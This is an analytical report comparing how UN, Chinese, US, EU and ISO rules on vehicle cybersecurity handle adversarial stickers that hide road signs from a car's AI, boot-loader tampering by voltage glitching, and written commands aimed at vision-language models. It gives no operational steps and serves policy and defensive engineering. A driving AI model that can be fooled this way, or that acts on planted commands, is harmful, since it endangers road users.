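One advantage of a workshop visit is that a mechanic can deal with a brake unit that fails halfway through its update. For remote updates, the maker can get some of the same protection by installing only while the car is parked, keeping the old version as a backup and starting with a few hundred cars, though each precaution adds to the delay. Until the fix arrives, the maker can block the vulnerable message at the gateway or turn off the affected function. For an error in a chip's ROM, these measures may be all it can ever offer.

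## What do vehicle regulations and standards require, and what do they leave out?

European and Chinese rules require carmakers to identify threats to a car's computers and defend against them, but they set no measurable level of resistance to road signs designed to deceive the car's AI. The rules are more specific about altered start-up software, but they don't specify how well the protections must withstand an attacker who has the computer on a workbench. The United States has no binding cybersecurity standard for cars, but it restricts Chinese and Russian suppliers.

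### A certificate for managing risk

In Europe and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. This is an authority's confirmation that the model meets the rules. The conditions for cybersecurity are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), named after the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The regulation became mandatory in the EU for new types in July 2022 and for all newly registered cars two years later, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. It works in five steps:

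1. The maker sets up a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding risks, reducing them and responding to attacks. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
2. For each type of vehicle, the maker carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. It must consider every threat in the regulation's annex and any other relevant risk.
3. The maker adds "proportionate" protections and tests them.
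4. The authority checks the documents and tests some of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high.
5. The maker monitors the cars after sale and reports at least once a year. Its management system must cover them until the last one is off the road.

Only the carmaker can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. A chip company or camera supplier has duties only if the carmaker puts them in a contract, and those duties may vary between carmakers.

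The annex pairs each threat with a protection, and the wording varies in strength. A car "shall" verify messages from other vehicles and the roadside, but the maker only "should" consider ways to detect false messages on the car's own CAN bus. The devices that unlocked Full Self-Driving and led to police cases in Korea sent false messages of this kind. The annex does require security controls on external ports, which may stop some of these devices.

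### Rules for updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the carmaker to record the purpose of each software update, the systems it may affect, and whether it changes anything an authority has approved. The carmaker must also confirm that the update passed its checks. A summary by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) adds that the car must protect updates against tampering, install them only when it has enough power, and restore its functions if an update fails.

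The regulation also provides for software identification numbers, which link a car's software to its approvals. Revised rules for these numbers have been binding since 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

New weights for a driving model are an update like any other, so the maker has to judge whether the earlier test results still apply to the car. This is hard to judge for a neural network, because retraining it to recognise one kind of obstacle can change how it responds to others. An identification number only identifies the release in the car, so it can't be used to check how that release drives.

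### The new rules for automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them object.

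The new regulation relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service, and less on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Hodge and colleagues argue that it must also show the system will stay safe in use. The car should therefore keep checking its safety requirements on the road and record any violation that would undermine the case.

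It is less clear how the regulation will fit with the cybersecurity rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN task force on cybersecurity still had a review of the "cyber and software requirements" for automated driving on its September 2026 agenda.

A separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers systems that need a supervising driver. Makers must report yearly on how these systems perform, but only until production of the model ends, as a German paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs notes. The same paper raises the question of who will carry out the duties that continue after sale if a maker goes out of business. Such a maker's cars could keep their type approval for years with nobody watching for attacks or issuing fixes.

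### China, the United States and the AI Act

China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new models since January 2026 and will extend to already approved models in 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment. It adds technical requirements for external connections, communications, updates and data, along with methods for testing them. For example, in the onboard system that receives and distributes updates, the root of trust, boot loader and firmware must either resist alteration or fail to start once altered.

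In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes voluntary advice and can force a recall if a flaw amounts to a safety defect, usually after the cars are on the road.

The Commerce Department's binding connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bars certain software and communications hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The software ban covers automated driving systems, but it covers driver assistance that needs constant supervision only if the software also handles the car's communications. The rule may reduce the risk of a supplier planting a backdoor under government pressure, but it does not address flaws that suppliers introduce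 by mistake.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. But it exempts products under type-approval law, including cars, from most of its direct duties. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the Act as requiring robustness in automated driving, which overstates its present effect.

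### Four standards for one missed pedestrian

Engineers mostly use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to show that they have done their work properly. These standards aren't laws, but the Vehicle Certification Agency notes that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to one of them, ISO/SAE 21434.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The relevant standard depends on the cause:

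- If a memory chip failed, ISO 26262 applies. It covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, including mistakes in their design.
- If everything worked as designed but low sun blinded the camera, ISO 21448 applies. It covers hazards that arise without a fault because the design isn't good enough for the situation.
- If an intruder suppressed the braking request, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. It describes how to analyse threats and manage cybersecurity from the first design to the end of support.
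- If the training data contained too few pedestrians at night, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most specific guidance. It deals with AI in road vehicles and supplements the two safety standards.

Pavlitska and colleagues found in their review that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. They report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data, and that the American standard ANSI/UL 4600 names adversarial weaknesses and requires makers to justify their safety claims rigorously. They conclude that even together, the standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

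### A sticker that hides a stop sign

UNECE Regulation 155 doesn't mention stickers on street signs. The nearest entry in its annex is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex's protection against this is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help here because someone who puts a sticker on a sign never accesses the car. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, but as a protection against falsified records such as mileage.

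The maker's duty to consider any other relevant risk should cover the sticker, and where the annex's protection isn't sufficient, the maker has to find another. A maker could argue that a sticker isn't a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but that would be a poor argument for a car that acts on the signs it reads. The regulation doesn't specify how many stickers to test, at what distances, or how often the car must still detect the sign.

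The ISO standard that applies to a sticker on a road sign depends on why it is there. ISO 21448 applies if a child put it there for fun and the car misses the sign, while ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone designed the same sticker to fool the car. The camera image could be identical in both cases, so a manufacturer that gives the two analyses to separate teams may do the work twice or find that each team left it to the other.

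### A swapped boot loader

The rules deal much better with attackers who replace the driving computer's startup program. Regulation 155's annex lists fabricated software, tampered updates, stolen signing keys and debug ports left over from development as threats. It also lists protections, including secure update procedures, access control and secure key storage, for example in hardware security modules. The maker must analyse all of these threats, and the authority may test the protections.

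However, the regulation mentions neither secure boot nor fault injection, and the authority concentrates its tests on risks that the maker's own assessment rated high. Two of the ISO/SAE 21434 methods that Breier and Hou examined let a maker rate voltage glitching as a low risk just because it needs physical access, and the authority then has little reason to test it. New Teslas with Hardware 4 have presumably gone through this process in Europe, yet the Berlin researchers needed about six seconds on average to defeat the computer's start-up check.

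The Chinese requirement comes closest to a direct test, since an inspector can alter the boot loader and see whether the system starts. But it applies to the update system, which may be separate from the driving computer, and it doesn't specify how well the system must resist glitching.

The table compares what each document requires for the two threats.

| Document | Sticker on a stop sign | Swapped boot loader |
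|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Maker should analyse it as another relevant risk; no set test or level | Maker must analyse it; authority may test the protection; no set level |
| UN Regulation 156 | Relevant only if the maker responds with an update | Maker must protect updates; no level for attacks on a bench |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Presumably part of the maker's safety case | Presumably left mostly to Regulation 155 |
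| GB 44495-2024 | General risk assessment only | Specific requirement and test for the update system |
| US rules | No required analysis or test | No required analysis or test |
| EU AI Act | Covers such attacks, but not directly for cars | No direct duty for cars |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Maker and suppliers analyse it; no set level | Maker and suppliers analyse it; no set level |
| ISO 26262 | Outside its scope, since nothing is faulty | Outside its scope if deliberate |
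| ISO 21448 | Covered only if nobody meant to deceive the car | Outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommends robustness testing; no set level | Not its subject |

### Combining the two analyses

Pavlitska and colleagues propose combining the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 into one procedure for safety and security, which would help with the sticker.

The safety and security analyses start from the same description of the system, here software that turns camera images into a list of objects for the planner. The safety engineers ask in which situations the software could fail, while the security engineers ask what an attacker could damage. Each group writes down its scenarios and rates them using its usual method. The safety engineers then set goals, and the security engineers decide how to treat each risk.

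The safety analysis gives the worst rating for the driver's chance to recover when small changes mislead the network, because a car at the higher levels of automation has no driver to step in. The security analysis rates a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as a high risk, and the suggested treatment includes training the network on deceptive images. The two results show that both groups need the same improvement, so they can share the tests and the cost.

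The likelihood ratings are the weakest part of the analysis. The study rates the sticker attack's feasibility as only "medium" because the attacker must get close, but walking up to a parked car or a street sign takes no skill. The tests on production cars would support a lower rating for hiding a real sign than for showing a fake one. The study also gives a low feasibility rating to inserting an implausible object because it is "detectable if monitored". This assumes a working monitor, but whether one is needed is among the things the analysis is supposed to establish.

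Pavlitska and colleagues relied on their own judgement and suggest using incident data or several experts in future. Incident data will be scarce for attacks that have hardly happened yet. Experiments on the maker's own car would probably help more, because they can replace a word such as "medium" with a measured success rate. The resulting safety goal, to "ensure robustness" against manipulated inputs, also contains no number that an authority could check.

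### Process rules or performance tests?

The best argument for flexible rules is that attacks change faster than regulations. If a regulator had required tests against a fixed list of printed stickers in 2020, those tests would have missed both the art-like fake signs of 2025 and written commands aimed at vision-language models. A fixed test also encourages makers to prepare only for that test. Tramèr found that many detectors of adversarial inputs owed their good results to tests against fixed attacks. Regulation 155 requires a maker to keep its risk assessment up to date after approval, watch for new attacks and confirm every year that its protections still work.

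The argument against this approach is that words such as "proportionate", "appropriate" and "reasonable timeframe" don't set a required result. Two makers can follow the same procedures and sell cars with the same approval mark, even though a deceptive road sign fools one car far more easily than the other. Buyers can't look up the difference because authorities don't disclose makers' confidential technical information. So although compliance is fair evidence that somebody considered the threats, it is only weak evidence that the car resists them.

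Authorities also differ, as each one decides what minimum performance it accepts for each requirement. It shares this with the others through a secure database. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany has reported a case in which one authority certified a maker's management system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Germany proposed that the same authority should do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities. The two countries joined a wider proposal on approval authorities in May 2026, but the question was still on the task force's agenda in September.

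In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA describes the new rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

Regulators could keep the process rules and add measurements. A testing body could design new stickers and fake signs each year, keep them secret until the test, and publish how often each car reacted wrongly. If a sticker never worked in 300 independent passes, the body could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 1%. The body could also report how long it takes to defeat the boot loader's start-up check on several boards using a standard set of equipment. Publishing results would be more useful than setting a pass mark, because nobody yet knows how much resistance is enough, and it would give makers a reason to improve beyond the minimum.

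Some of this wouldn't require a new regulation. When authorities disagree about methods and criteria under Regulation 155, the UN working party must agree on a common interpretation, and every authority then has to follow it.
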